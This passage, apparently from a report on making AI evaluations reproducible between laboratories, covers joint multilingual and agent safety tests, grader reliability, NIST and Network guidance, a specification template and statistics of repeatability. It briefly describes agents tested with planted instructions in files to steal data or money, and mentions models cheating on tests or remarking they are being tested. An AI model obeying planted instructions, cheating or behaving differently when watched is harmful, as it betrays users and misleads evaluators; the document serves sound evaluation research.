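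The tests shared a list of prompts, but translation made them less alike. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which is harmless. Another prompt asked for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotator who marked the Cantonese answers pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so providing the text broke no rule there. The models also didn't always answer in the language of the prompt, and one answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. A difference in results between two languages may therefore come from the translation, the local law or the model's grasp of the language, as well as from its safeguards.

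The model grader disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. These rates overstate how well the grader did its main job, which was to find harmful answers. The annotators marked 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers as unacceptable, and the grader caught only 41 of them. Because it raised no false alarms, it still agreed with the annotators about acceptability 90% of the time. The model would have scored about 90% with the grader's marks and 80% with the annotators' marks. For the other model, the grader missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers.

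In many of these cases, the model began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the grader apparently treated the warning as enough.

The human marks were also an imperfect reference. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Farsi and Telugu had one annotator each. According to the Japanese team, the annotators could see which model had answered and what mark the machine had given, which may have moved their marks closer to the machine's. If so, the true disagreement between humans and the machine was larger than measured.

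*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a separate cybersecurity test. The UK ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks, ten times per task, and members used the same software, Inspect, to study the records. Because they agreed on prompts and software at the start, they avoided much of the work of reconciling results, which had slowed the pilot. But the institutes avoided disagreement largely because the UK did all the runs, so the smoother process is not evidence that their results would have matched if each had run the tests.

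### Agents that might leak data or commit fraud

The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data or money. In the rest, the request was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

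Singapore again did the main runs. Model A, the larger of the two agents, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, averaging 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. Vij and colleagues had found far higher rates for chatbots, but they used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

The overall pass rate is hard to interpret because "pass" means something different in each type of task. Refusing counts as a pass on a harmful request but as a failure on a harmless one. Since 93 of the 156 tasks were harmful requests, an agent that refused everything would have passed 60%, more than either model achieved in any language. The French team recommended reporting each type of task separately.

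An agent can also pass a safety test because it is incompetent. Model B passed more of the leakage tasks in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian annotators thought this was because the agents had trouble following planted instructions in Farsi. The agents often began a harmful task and then failed to use the tools correctly. A more capable model might therefore do worse on this test.

Two language models served as graders. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that they disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time on average. They were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the human annotators in Mandarin. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the graders classed the request as harmless.

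This exercise does contain a small comparison between institutes, though the report doesn't present it as one. Japan's staff marked the English runs that Singapore had produced. The Australian team's section gives another set of English figures, which add up to the overall rates of 57% and 24% elsewhere in the report, so these are probably the official marks. The Japanese team warns that its letters for the models may not match the rest of the report, but the figures are close enough to pair them:

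| Type of task (number of tasks) | Model A, official | Model A, Japan | Model B, official | Model B, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud (64) | 56% | 58% | 44% | 44% |
| Harmful request, leak (29) | 34% | 31% | 10% | 10% |
| Planted instruction, fraud (13) | 31% | 31% | 23% | 15% |
| Planted instruction, leak (25) | 84% | 84% | 4% | 4% |
| Harmless request, leak (25) | 72% | 68% | 12% | 28% |

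Half of the ten pairs are identical, and four differ by the equivalent of one task. In the remaining pair, Model B on harmless requests, the official marks imply three passes and Japan's imply seven. Many of these runs ended in technical failures, and the annotators may have disagreed about how to count them. Over all 156 tasks, the two sets of marks differ by less than one point for Model A and about two for Model B.

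The two sets of marks agree fairly well, but Japan was checking Singapore's marks and may have had them at hand. Two sets of marks can also give the same percentage while disagreeing about individual tasks. Both sets are for the same recorded runs, so the table shows only how much the marking varied. If Japan had run the agents itself, differences between the runs would also have affected its scores.

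People still agreed with each other far more than with the automated graders. For planted instructions in English, Japan's annotators passed Model A on 66% of the tasks, while one of the graders passed it on 26%. For harmless requests to Model B, the annotators passed 28% and the grader passed 72%. Averaging partly cancels errors in opposite directions, so an institute that checked only the overall pass rate might conclude that the grader was reasonably accurate.

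### Agents in cybersecurity tests

In the other half of the exercise, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, called E and F, on 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string of text. The institutes agreed to start with the same tools, a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then changed different settings.

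This design could have allowed a proper comparison between institutes if each had published its own scores for the starting set-up, but Seah and colleagues pool the results. Their analysis estimates the effects of the benchmark, model, temperature, token limit, prompt and tools, but has no term for the institute. If one institute's machines had lowered the scores, the analysis might have attributed the difference to whichever setting that institute was varying.

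The choice of benchmark mattered most. Both models succeeded in more than half of their attempts on Intercode but only around a tenth on Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on success, partly because the agents worked around the missing tool. Doubling the token limit to 5 million also barely improved success. Model E had reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it was using up its tokens without getting closer to an answer.

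Higher temperatures lowered one model's scores. In the detailed results this was Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, but the list of key findings names Model F. The likely reason for the drop is two other settings, which excluded improbable tokens for Model F but not for Model E, so the same temperature allowed much more randomness in Model E. A laboratory that copied the temperature but not these two settings would be running a different test. In the fraud and leakage tasks, South Korea found no significant effect of temperature on Model A, so the result from one model and benchmark doesn't generalize to others.

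Faults in the puzzles or the test set-up caused some of the failures. One Intercode puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any laboratory with the same copy of the puzzle would reproduce that fault. Another puzzle required a file from the internet that the agent couldn't reach from the test machine, although the file opened normally in a web browser. Both models failed this puzzle every time, but they might have solved it at a laboratory with a different network set-up.

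The institutes recommend trying a few settings on a small number of tasks and choosing the best for each model before the full test. This helps show what a model can do, but two laboratories that follow the advice may choose different settings and get different scores. To compare scores between laboratories, one laboratory would have to choose the settings and the others copy them.

### Joint tests outside the Network's exercises

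The American and British institutes also work together. NIST's news page lists a joint test of a model before its release, from when the American centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and another joint project from around the summer of 2026. Their testers also worked as one team on the agent-hijacking evaluation of January 2025. Pooling skills can make a test much better, but a joint test doesn't show whether either institute would have got the same result alone.

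In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. This gave each company an outside view of its models' weaknesses. The two companies used different tests and looked for partly different problems, so neither was repeating the other's work. If one reported more failures than the other, the cause could be the models, the tests or the way the testers counted.

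### What a stricter comparison would need

GSM8K is the only test in the three exercises that gives a rough estimate of how much results differ between whole laboratories. It is an easy benchmark, and only three institutes ran it, on one model. Three scores are too few to estimate the usual spread reliably. The institutes also met every week, so the pilot is evidence that laboratories can get similar scores when they share code and talk to each other, but a standard has to work for a laboratory that has only the document.

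The Network could test this with what it already has. Several institutes would run the same open model from the same written protocol, repeat the test a few times each, and submit their scores and logs before seeing anyone else's results. They could then look for bugs together, as in 2024, and publish their scores from before and after the corrections. The original scores would show how well the protocol works, and comparing them with the corrected scores would show how much of the disagreement came from mistakes. The Network's first best practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July 2026, would be an obvious protocol to try.

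## What must a test specification contain for another laboratory to repeat it?

A laboratory can repeat a test if the specification states every choice that could change the score, from the exact questions to the rule for averaging the marks. The two main official guides to these choices are NIST's draft AI 800-2 and the best practice document that the Network published in July 2026. Both explain what a tester must decide and record, but leave most of the decisions to the tester. Two laboratories that follow the same guide can therefore run quite different tests, and neither can repeat the other's test without a completed specification for it.

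### NIST's draft AI 800-2

NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, released the draft on 30 January 2026 under the title *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. In an automated evaluation, software marks the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March and described the main audience as technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI systems. The Network still cited the document as an initial public draft in July, and no final or renumbered version seems to have appeared since.

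The NIST draft has three stages. Testers begin by writing down what they want to measure and how somebody will use the result, and then choose benchmarks. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that they should document whether each benchmark measures the capability directly or is a proxy. Questions from a medical exam, for example, are a proxy for skill at advising patients. According to Smith, the draft describes automated benchmarks as most useful for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time.

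The middle stage covers the protocol, the code, the run and debugging. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for designing a protocol. They are comparability between models, external validity (the result should hold in real use), cost control and performance optimisation (NIST's term for elicitation). The draft treats the decision about internet access as particularly important.

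The last stage is analysis and reporting. Testers should state the uncertainty of a score, consider publishing the result for each question as well as the average, and limit their claims to what they tested. A tester might report that a model scored 72% on 295 questions about train tickets, but not that it understands train fares. The draft also describes an emerging practice of releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model received and wrote. NIST evidently didn't regard its list of practices as settled, since it asked commenters which were established and which were only emerging.

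AI 800-2 focuses on capabilities, although it says that many of its practices also apply to robustness tests. The Princeton researchers wanted it to give reliability as much weight as capabilities.

### The Network's best practice document

The Network wrote for a narrower audience of third-party evaluators who test other people's models with existing benchmarks. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the Network's guide as a complement to AI 800-2, with more specific advice on matters such as elicitation. NIST said that the consensus the Network's members reached in December 2025 reflected much of CAISI's work, including the draft, so the agreement between the two guides is not independent evidence that their advice is right.

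The most specific advice is to divide a benchmark's questions into three separate sets, as NAAIMES recommends. Testers try things out by hand on two to five questions, adjust prompts and settings on another 70–80%, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the score they report. The last set is kept separate because tuning can select prompts and settings that scored well by chance. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts, each with a true score of 70%, on a different 100 questions each. The best of the 20 will score almost 79% on average, and only a test on fresh questions will show that it is no better than the others.

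A small evaluation set makes the score less precise. For example, 30% of GPQA Diamond is only 59 questions. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error is about 6 percentage points on those questions, compared with about 3 on the full set. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

Laboratories can also get different results because they split a benchmark differently. When a benchmark has no official split, the Network tells evaluators to make their own and document it. If two laboratories each draw 30% of the questions at random, only about a third of their evaluation questions will be the same. To repeat a result, a laboratory therefore needs the list of questions, not just the percentages.

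To catch a faulty copy of a model, the Network suggests using the exploratory questions to check that results are broadly consistent with published scores. With only five questions, this check will miss many faults. If a fault has reduced a model's true score from 80% to 60%, the model will still get at least four of the five right about a third of the time.

The document doesn't cover how to build a benchmark or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents, studies of human uplift and tests in which people attack a system, so it leaves out most of the security tests that a robustness requirement needs. The Network leaves open which steps a tester with little money should prioritize and whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.

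The two guides differ mainly in coverage. AI 800-2 includes agent systems and has a full stage on analysis and reporting. The Network's document has less on both, but it gives numbers for the data split and has a stricter rule that scoring should always be the same for all models in a comparison. Neither guide sets a standard prompt, number of runs or temperature.

### Fourteen fields and the failures they prevent

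The specification below turns the practices in the two guides into fields that a tester can fill in:

| Field | What to state | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and construct | The decision to inform, the ability to measure and what the test leaves out | Readers apply the score to an ability that nobody tested |
| Items and version | The benchmark version and a list of question numbers | Laboratories ask different questions |
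| Data split | Which questions the tester used for tuning and which for the reported score | The score includes luck from tuning |
| Prompts | The full text, including solved examples and inserted dates, and the number of alternatives tried | Different wording changes the answers |
| Model version and provider | A dated version or a copy of the model file, who ran it and with what precision | Laboratories test different models under one name |
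| Inference settings | Temperature, limits on improbable tokens, reasoning effort and token limit | One laboratory's answers are more random or get cut off |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, and any attempts to get round them | One laboratory measures ability and another measures willingness to answer |
| Tools | Every tool, and whether the model had internet access | One model can look up the answers |
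| Runs per item | The number of attempts at each question | A lucky run looks typical |
| Grader and validation | The program or model, its instructions and a comparison with human marks | The same answer gets different marks |
| Aggregation rule | How the marks become a score | Laboratories calculate different quantities from the same marks |
| Code commit | The identifier of the exact state of the code | A change in the harness goes unnoticed |
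| Logs | What the tester keeps and who can see it | Nobody can trace the cause of a gap |
| Exclusions | Questions, failed requests and refusals left out, with reasons | Laboratories divide by different totals |

The objective needs more thought than the other fields, because no later step can correct a poor choice. According to AISI, the French institute INESIA recommends asking which results would change the next step. The construct is the ability the test should measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". For example, if an arithmetic test puts each sum in a long story, a low score may reflect poor reading.

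The specification must state the aggregation rule, which combines repeated attempts into one score, because different rules can give very different scores. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three of five attempts. It scores 0.6 if the rule averages the attempts and 1 if the majority decides. It also scores 1 under pass@5, which counts a question as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, but 0 if all five must succeed. Averaging suits a buyer who wants to know about typical use, while pass@5 is closer to what an attacker with five attempts could achieve.

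A version number can't replace the code commit. In the Network's recommended numbering scheme, a bug fix changes only the last digit, for example from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1. But a small fix can have a large effect, as EleutherAI's correction to its MMLU program did, and a tester might well have classed that correction as a bug fix.

### A completed specification

In this invented example, a passengers' association tests an open model called Larch 2 on a benchmark called TicketBench.

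1. Objective and construct: The association will recommend the model for advice on train tickets only if it scores above 90%. The test measures whether the model can name the cheapest valid ticket from a fare table. It doesn't cover bookings, refunds or languages other than English.

2. Items and version: TicketBench 1.2.0, all 1,000 questions, in the random order of the published list.

3. Data split: Questions 1–5 are for exploration, 6–705 for tuning and 706–1,000 for the reported score.

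4. Prompts: The file "prompt-14" contains the full text, with no solved examples and the date set to 1 November 2026. The testers tried 20 prompts once each on the tuning questions and chose the one with the highest score.

5. Model version and provider: The October 2026 release of Larch 2, which the association runs on one named type of GPU with 16-bit numbers and no quantisation. The association keeps a copy of the model file.

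6. Inference settings: Temperature 0.7, no limits on improbable tokens, medium reasoning effort and at most 8,000 tokens per answer.

7. Safeguards: The model has its usual safety training and no extra filter. The testers did not try to get round its refusals.

8. Tools: None, and no internet access.

9. Runs per item: Five, which gives 1,475 answers.

10. Grader and validation: A second language model, with its version and instructions on file, compares each answer with the key. Two people marked 200 randomly chosen answers from the final run without seeing the grader's marks, and agreed that 60 were wrong. The grader caught 56 of those 60 and wrongly failed three of the other 140.

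11. Aggregation rule: The score is the average of the five marks for each question, averaged over the 295 questions.

12. Code commit: 4f9c2e7 in the association's public repository, with a list of library versions.

13. Logs: The association keeps every prompt, answer, token count and grader's reply for five years, with labels for exploration, tuning and final runs. Other laboratories can ask for copies.

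14. Exclusions: None. The harness repeats a failed request until it gets an answer. Refusals and cut-off answers count as wrong.

Suppose the grader passes 1,068 of the 1,475 answers, a score of 72.4%. In the sample of 200, it passed 141 answers and the human graders passed 140, so its pass rate was half a percentage point too high. Subtracting this gives a corrected score of 71.9%. The Network recommends a fuller version of this correction, prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine marks with a few human ones and calculates the uncertainty. The correction doesn't change the decision here, because both figures are far below 90%.

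### Identical prompts or the best prompt for each model

The association chose its prompt to suit Larch 2. To test a second model, it can use the same prompt or look for one that suits that model better, but the two tests would measure different things.

Giving every model the same prompt prevents testers from putting more work into one model's prompt than another's. This matters when a developer compares its own product with a rival's, because the developer knows its own model better and has a reason to make it look good. Identical prompts also take little work to prepare, and they suit a buyer who plans to switch between models without rewriting software.

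The same prompt can suit one model and confuse another. Tuning the prompt for each model gives a better idea of what that model can do. This is especially important in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score caused by a bad prompt would be falsely reassuring.

If testers tune a prompt and publish it, another laboratory can use it to repeat their result. But when that laboratory tests a new model, it has to repeat the search for a good prompt, and the result then depends on its testers' skill and patience.

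The Network's solution is to keep the scoring the same in all cases and standardise the prompts as far as the test's purpose requires. A tester can also fix the amount of prompt tuning, for example by trying 20 candidate prompts for each model on the same tuning questions and running the best one only once on the evaluation questions. Reporting each model's score with a common prompt also helps. If one model goes from 80% with the common prompt to 82% with its own, and another goes from 74% to 81%, the gap shrinks from six points to one, so most of the original gap came from the prompt.

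A team that knows one family of models will use its 20 attempts on that family better, so an equal budget doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The Network allows testers to have a language model write the candidate prompts, which can reduce this problem. The specification must then also name that model and its settings, and the generated prompts may still work better for some models than for others.

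Another option is to run every model with the same set of prompts. *CreditAudit* (2026) asks the same questions under different routine instructions, such as "be concise", "check the answer" or "give only the letter". This shows how much each model's score depends on the instruction. It is easier to repeat than tuning, but it won't find an unusual prompt that brings out a model's full ability.

### OLMES, Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards

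OLMES, a 2024 standard from the Allen Institute for AI, fixes many of the values that the official guides leave open. It covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and specifies the prompt format, the five solved examples and how to adjust for answer length when comparing probabilities. As a compromise between using identical prompts and tuning them for each model, OLMES scores every model in two ways and counts the higher score. In one, the model chooses a letter, and in the other, it assigns a probability to the full text of each answer. This helps small models, which may identify the right answer from its text but have trouble matching it to a letter.

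A laboratory that follows OLMES has few choices left to make. But OLMES is narrow in scope and doesn't cover how to mark an essay or test a model that reasons at length. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for commercial models.

Every Eval Ever, the project of Batzner and colleagues, provides a common file format for recording the settings a tester used, and a public collection of results in that format. It doesn't prescribe the settings themselves. Reuel and colleagues describe converters that turn the output of HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect into this format. The format has fields for the temperature, the token limit, the prompt template, the reasoning setting, and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. It can hold the result for each question as well as the average. A computer can therefore search thousands of records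 for two tests of the same model and list the settings that differ.

Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues, add a layer for readers. They combine the records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and show four signals:

- Reproducibility: whether the record lacks settings that another tester would need.
- Completeness: how many of the documentation fields contain anything.
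- Provenance: whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, with notes on known risks of the benchmark.
- Comparability: whether the set-ups differ, and how far apart the scores from different sources are.

Each score also has a path of up to five levels, from the benchmark family down to the metric, so readers can see which part of a benchmark the score covers.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to their collection of about 100,000 results and found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers' records had none of the settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' had 16.6% of them. These figures describe the collected records, so a developer may have published a setting that is missing from the database.

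Reuel and colleagues don't require testers to fill in every field, because earlier forms completed by hand were never widely adopted. They also leave out most of what happens before the final run, such as trial runs and commitments made in advance, because published results rarely include it. A reader of a card may therefore not learn that a tester tried 50 prompts and reported the best. Preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their plan before they start, can fill this gap.

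| Document or format | Does it tell testers which settings to use? | Can a computer compare two records? |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 and the Network's document | Rarely | No |
| OLMES | Yes, for ten benchmarks | Only if testers publish their output files |
| Every Eval Ever | No | Yes |
| Evaluation Cards | No | Yes, and they flag missing settings |

A laboratory could use several of these together. It might take its settings from OLMES, publish the run in the Every Eval Ever format, and check the resulting card for missing fields.

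### What logs add to a score

A log shows what happened during a test, which may differ from what the tester intended and recorded on the form. If a provider drops the reasoning-effort setting, as happened to Epoch AI, the form will still list the effort as high, but the tester can notice in the log that the answers are not any longer than those given at the low setting.

Logs can also explain a gap between two laboratories. Suppose one laboratory's run gets 240 of 300 questions right (80%) and another's gets 228 (76%). The scores alone don't show why. If the logs show that the results differ on only 12 questions, and that the second run's answers to all 12 stop in mid-sentence, the token limit is the likely cause. But if the second run got 42 questions wrong that the first got right, and 30 right that the first got wrong, chance is a more likely explanation.

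The Network recommends keeping all model inputs and outputs, including the records of any language model that served as grader. Testers should label each log by purpose, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final one. They should also read some of the transcripts, especially those with failed or odd answers. This can reveal misunderstood instructions, formatting errors, refusals and cheating, such as finding the answers online. The transcripts may also show a model remarking that it is being tested. The Network asks testers to report such remarks because the model might behave differently in real use, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

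Few laboratories have time to read thousands of transcripts. They can have a program search for typical refusal phrases, or a language model look for cheating, but people then have to check a sample of the model's findings. The Network refers testers to a joint paper by the British and American institutes for a method of analysing logs. Complete logs contain the test questions, so publishing them risks putting those questions into the training data of later models.

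### The civil rights comments on AI 800-2

A complete specification can still describe a test of the wrong thing. This was the main concern of 18 civil rights and civil society organisations that commented on AI 800-2 in March 2026. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), they welcomed the effort to make tests reproducible but argued that testers make their most important decisions at the start, when they choose what to measure.

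The alliance had tried out the draft on a practical case, checking whether language models that recommended homes steered buyers towards different areas because of their race. A tester could check this by sending the same budget and preferences many times, changing only the buyer's race, and comparing the recommended areas. An ordinary accuracy benchmark wouldn't detect such a difference, however carefully the tester documented the benchmark.

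In its letter, the alliance asked NIST to make tests for discrimination an explicit part of evaluation objectives in areas such as housing, lending and employment, to require separate results for protected groups, and to support new benchmarks for these areas. The alliance's staff found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. They also warned that a company may withdraw the model used as the grader, and then nobody could run the test in its original form.

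NIST did not plan to publish the comments and has made no known public reply. Its best reply is probably that AI 800-2 explains how to measure something well and lets the tester choose the objective. A voluntary guideline can't require anyone to test for discrimination, and a list of compulsory objectives would have to cover every field from housing to chemistry. NIST has also said that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and that it expects to write guidelines for other kinds of test. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft, which lets organisations design their own assessments, would suit a housing assistant better.

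This is a good argument against compulsory objectives, but it doesn't answer the whole letter, because a guide to automated tests can still influence what people measure. The Network's own document warns that automation can push testers towards whatever a machine can score easily, and discrimination is often harder to score than a science question. NIST could recommend reporting results by group wherever the data allow it, without making any objective compulsory. Political support may be lacking, since the White House told NIST in 2025 to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF.

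Any test's grader may be withdrawn, so a specification should name a replacement in advance and require both graders to mark the same stored answers while the old one is still available. The tester can then measure how much the change of grader alone affects the score.

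## How close must two results be to count as the same?

Two results count as the same when the gap between them is below a limit chosen before the test. The limit can be based on chance alone, on the usual differences between laboratories, or on the largest error the user of the result can accept. In a test with 198 questions and five runs of each, chance might explain a gap of up to 1.8 percentage points, while the usual differences between laboratories might explain a gap of up to 5.9 points. But a small gap is good evidence of agreement only if the test was precise enough to detect a real difference.

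### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar questions

A score of 80% can describe how well a model does on exactly the questions in a benchmark, or how well it would do on all questions like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published as AI 800-3 in February 2026.

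Accuracy on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy, which also covers new questions, can both be estimated at 80%, but generalized accuracy needs a wider uncertainty interval. If a student takes the same exam paper twice, the mark will change only because of slips and lucky guesses, whereas on a paper with new questions it will also depend on whether they happen to suit the student.

Two laboratories checking each other's work should compare benchmark accuracy, since they can use the same questions. A buyer usually cares about generalized accuracy, because customers will ask different questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, says evaluators often don't specify which they mean. Many calculate a confidence interval from the standard deviation of the marks divided by the square root of the number of questions, which is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for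 benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without enough evidence that they differ on similar questions.

### The two standard errors

Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ. If each answer is marked 1 or 0, the mark has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero if the model always or never gets the question right. Let w, the variance within questions, be the average of these variances over all questions, and let b, the variance between questions, be the variance of the pᵢ.

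Averaging K independent runs divides the variance within a question by K, and averaging n questions divides it by n again. On a fixed benchmark nothing else varies, so

SE (this benchmark) = √(w / (nK)).

For similar questions, the n questions are a sample from a larger set, and another sample would have had other values of pᵢ. This adds b to the variance of each question's average:

SE (similar questions) = √((b + w/K) / n).

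*Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the same split and notes that more runs reduce only the part that comes from within questions.

Suppose a model answers 127 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond correctly in all five runs, 39 correctly in four of the five, and 32 incorrectly every time. Its average score is 80%. Only the 39 questions vary between runs, and each has a sample variance of 0.2, so w, the average variance between runs on the same question, is about 39 × 0.2 / 198, or 0.04. The 198 question averages have a variance of about 0.13. Chance variation across the K = 5 runs accounts for w/K = 0.008 of this, which leaves about 0.12 for b, the variance between questions.

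With b = 0.12 and w = 0.04, the standard errors are 0.64 and 2.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margins:

| Runs of each question | Margin for this benchmark | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.8 points | ±5.6 points |
| 5 | ±1.2 points | ±5.0 points |
| 20 | ±0.6 points | ±4.9 points |

For a buyer who cares about similar questions, extra runs soon stop narrowing the margin. To get that margin down to ±2 points with five runs, the tester would need about 1,230 questions. A tester who runs each question only once can't separate w from b, so they can't calculate the margin for the benchmark. The runs also have to be independent. If a provider stores the model's first answer and returns it five times, w will look like zero.

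When two laboratories use the same questions, the questions' difficulty affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares this to measuring the same patients before and after a treatment. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.64, or 0.90 points, so laboratories that follow the same protocol should differ by less than about 1.8 points 95% of the time. If each laboratory drew its own 198 questions, this threshold would be about 7.0 points. A laboratory that mistakenly used the wider threshold could dismiss as chance a six-point gap caused by a low token limit.

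A gap above 1.8 points suggests, but doesn't prove, that something in the protocol or the equipment differed. One pair in twenty will exceed the limit by chance, and ten laboratories form 45 pairs. If the cause is a different temperature or scoring method, adding questions and runs won't remove the gap. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends averaging over several such choices or reporting how much the score depends on them.

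### What a mixed model adds

AI 800-3 also demonstrates a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). It describes the chance of a correct answer with a formula. A simple version for model m and question i is

log(pᵢₘ / (1 − pᵢₘ)) = aₘ − dᵢ,

where aₘ is the model's ability and dᵢ is the question's difficulty. The difficulties follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. A model with an ability of 1.39 has an 80% chance on a question of average difficulty, 35% on one with a difficulty of 2, and 97% on one with a difficulty of −2. The evaluator estimates the abilities and the spread of difficulties from all the marks together, then averages the chance of success over the whole distribution to get generalized accuracy.

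Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading models, which they tested on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). On GPQA Diamond, the GLMM gave about the same generalized accuracy as plain averages, but with narrower intervals.

It also showed that chemistry was especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels were poor.

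Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why it helps to know w and b as well as the score. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether an argument is valid). On the penguin task, results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. A laboratory that wants a repeatable score therefore gains more from extra runs on Formal Fallacies, while a buyer who wants to generalise to new questions gains more from extra penguin questions.

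The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. The simple formula would fit badly if half the questions were trivial and the other half impossible, or if ten questions were about the same passage of text. It also assumes that a question's difficulty is the same for every model. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) suggests that this is too simple for reasoning tests, because much of the variation in its results depended on which system was answering which question. An evaluator can add a term to the formula for this, and NIST notes that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions.

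*ReasonBENCH* attributes only about 1% of the variance to repeat effects, which are shifts in a whole run's results. Repeated runs can still matter, because about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and much of that is probably the run-to-run variation in single answers that w measures. In the example above, w is also a quarter of the total.

Every interval for generalized accuracy, with or without a GLMM, treats the benchmark as a random sample of similar questions. GPQA Diamond is not a random sample of all difficult science questions. The margin of ±5.0 points is therefore reasonable for new questions by the same writers following the same rules, but it doesn't cover a hospital's questions about its own patients.

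### Repeatability and reproducibility limits

The calculation so far gives the gap to expect if two laboratories do everything alike. Other sciences also measure how far laboratories differ in practice, usually with the ISO 5725 series. Its basic model, set out in Part 1, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), is

y = m + B + e.

A laboratory's result y is the general average m, plus the laboratory's own deviation B, plus a random error e that changes with every measurement. For an AI test, y could be the average score over 198 questions and five runs. B would include anything that consistently raises or lowers one laboratory's scores, such as a stricter grader, and e would be the chance variation from those particular runs.

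The variances of B and e add up:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r².

Here s_r is the repeatability standard deviation, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation. The difference between two results has a standard deviation √2 times that of one result, and 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8. Two results from one laboratory should therefore differ by no more than 2.8s_r in 95% of cases, and single results from two laboratories by no more than 2.8s_R. ISO calls 2.8s_r the repeatability limit.

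With s_r = 0.64 and s_L = 2.0 points, s_R is 2.1, so the repeatability limit is about 1.8 points and the reproducibility limit is about 5.9. More runs barely reduce the reproducibility limit, which would still be 5.6 points if each laboratory ran the questions so often that s_r fell to zero. To reduce it further, the standards body has to find out why the laboratories differ and write a more exact protocol.

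Belz prefers a relative measure, the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average, with a correction for small samples. It can be used to compare results on different scales. For the essay-grading programs, it was about 4.5% for a version whose eight scores lay between 0.650 and 0.711, and 17% for the version with the outlier of 0.391. It works less well for percentages of correct answers. If laboratories' scores average 96% with a standard deviation of one point, the coefficient is about 1%, but if they report the same results as error rates, the average is 4% and the coefficient is 25%. ISO also advises caution with this measure, and limits in percentage points avoid the problem.

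### How a study estimates the spread between laboratories

Part 2 of ISO 5725 describes the study that produces these figures. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2021) has adopted the 2019 edition word for word, and the current edition, ISO (2025), differs mainly in corrected typing errors and updated references. In an AI version of the study, each laboratory would get the same model file and written protocol and carry out the whole test at least twice. Five laboratories might report these invented scores:

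| Laboratory | First test | Second test | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.7 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 1.4 |
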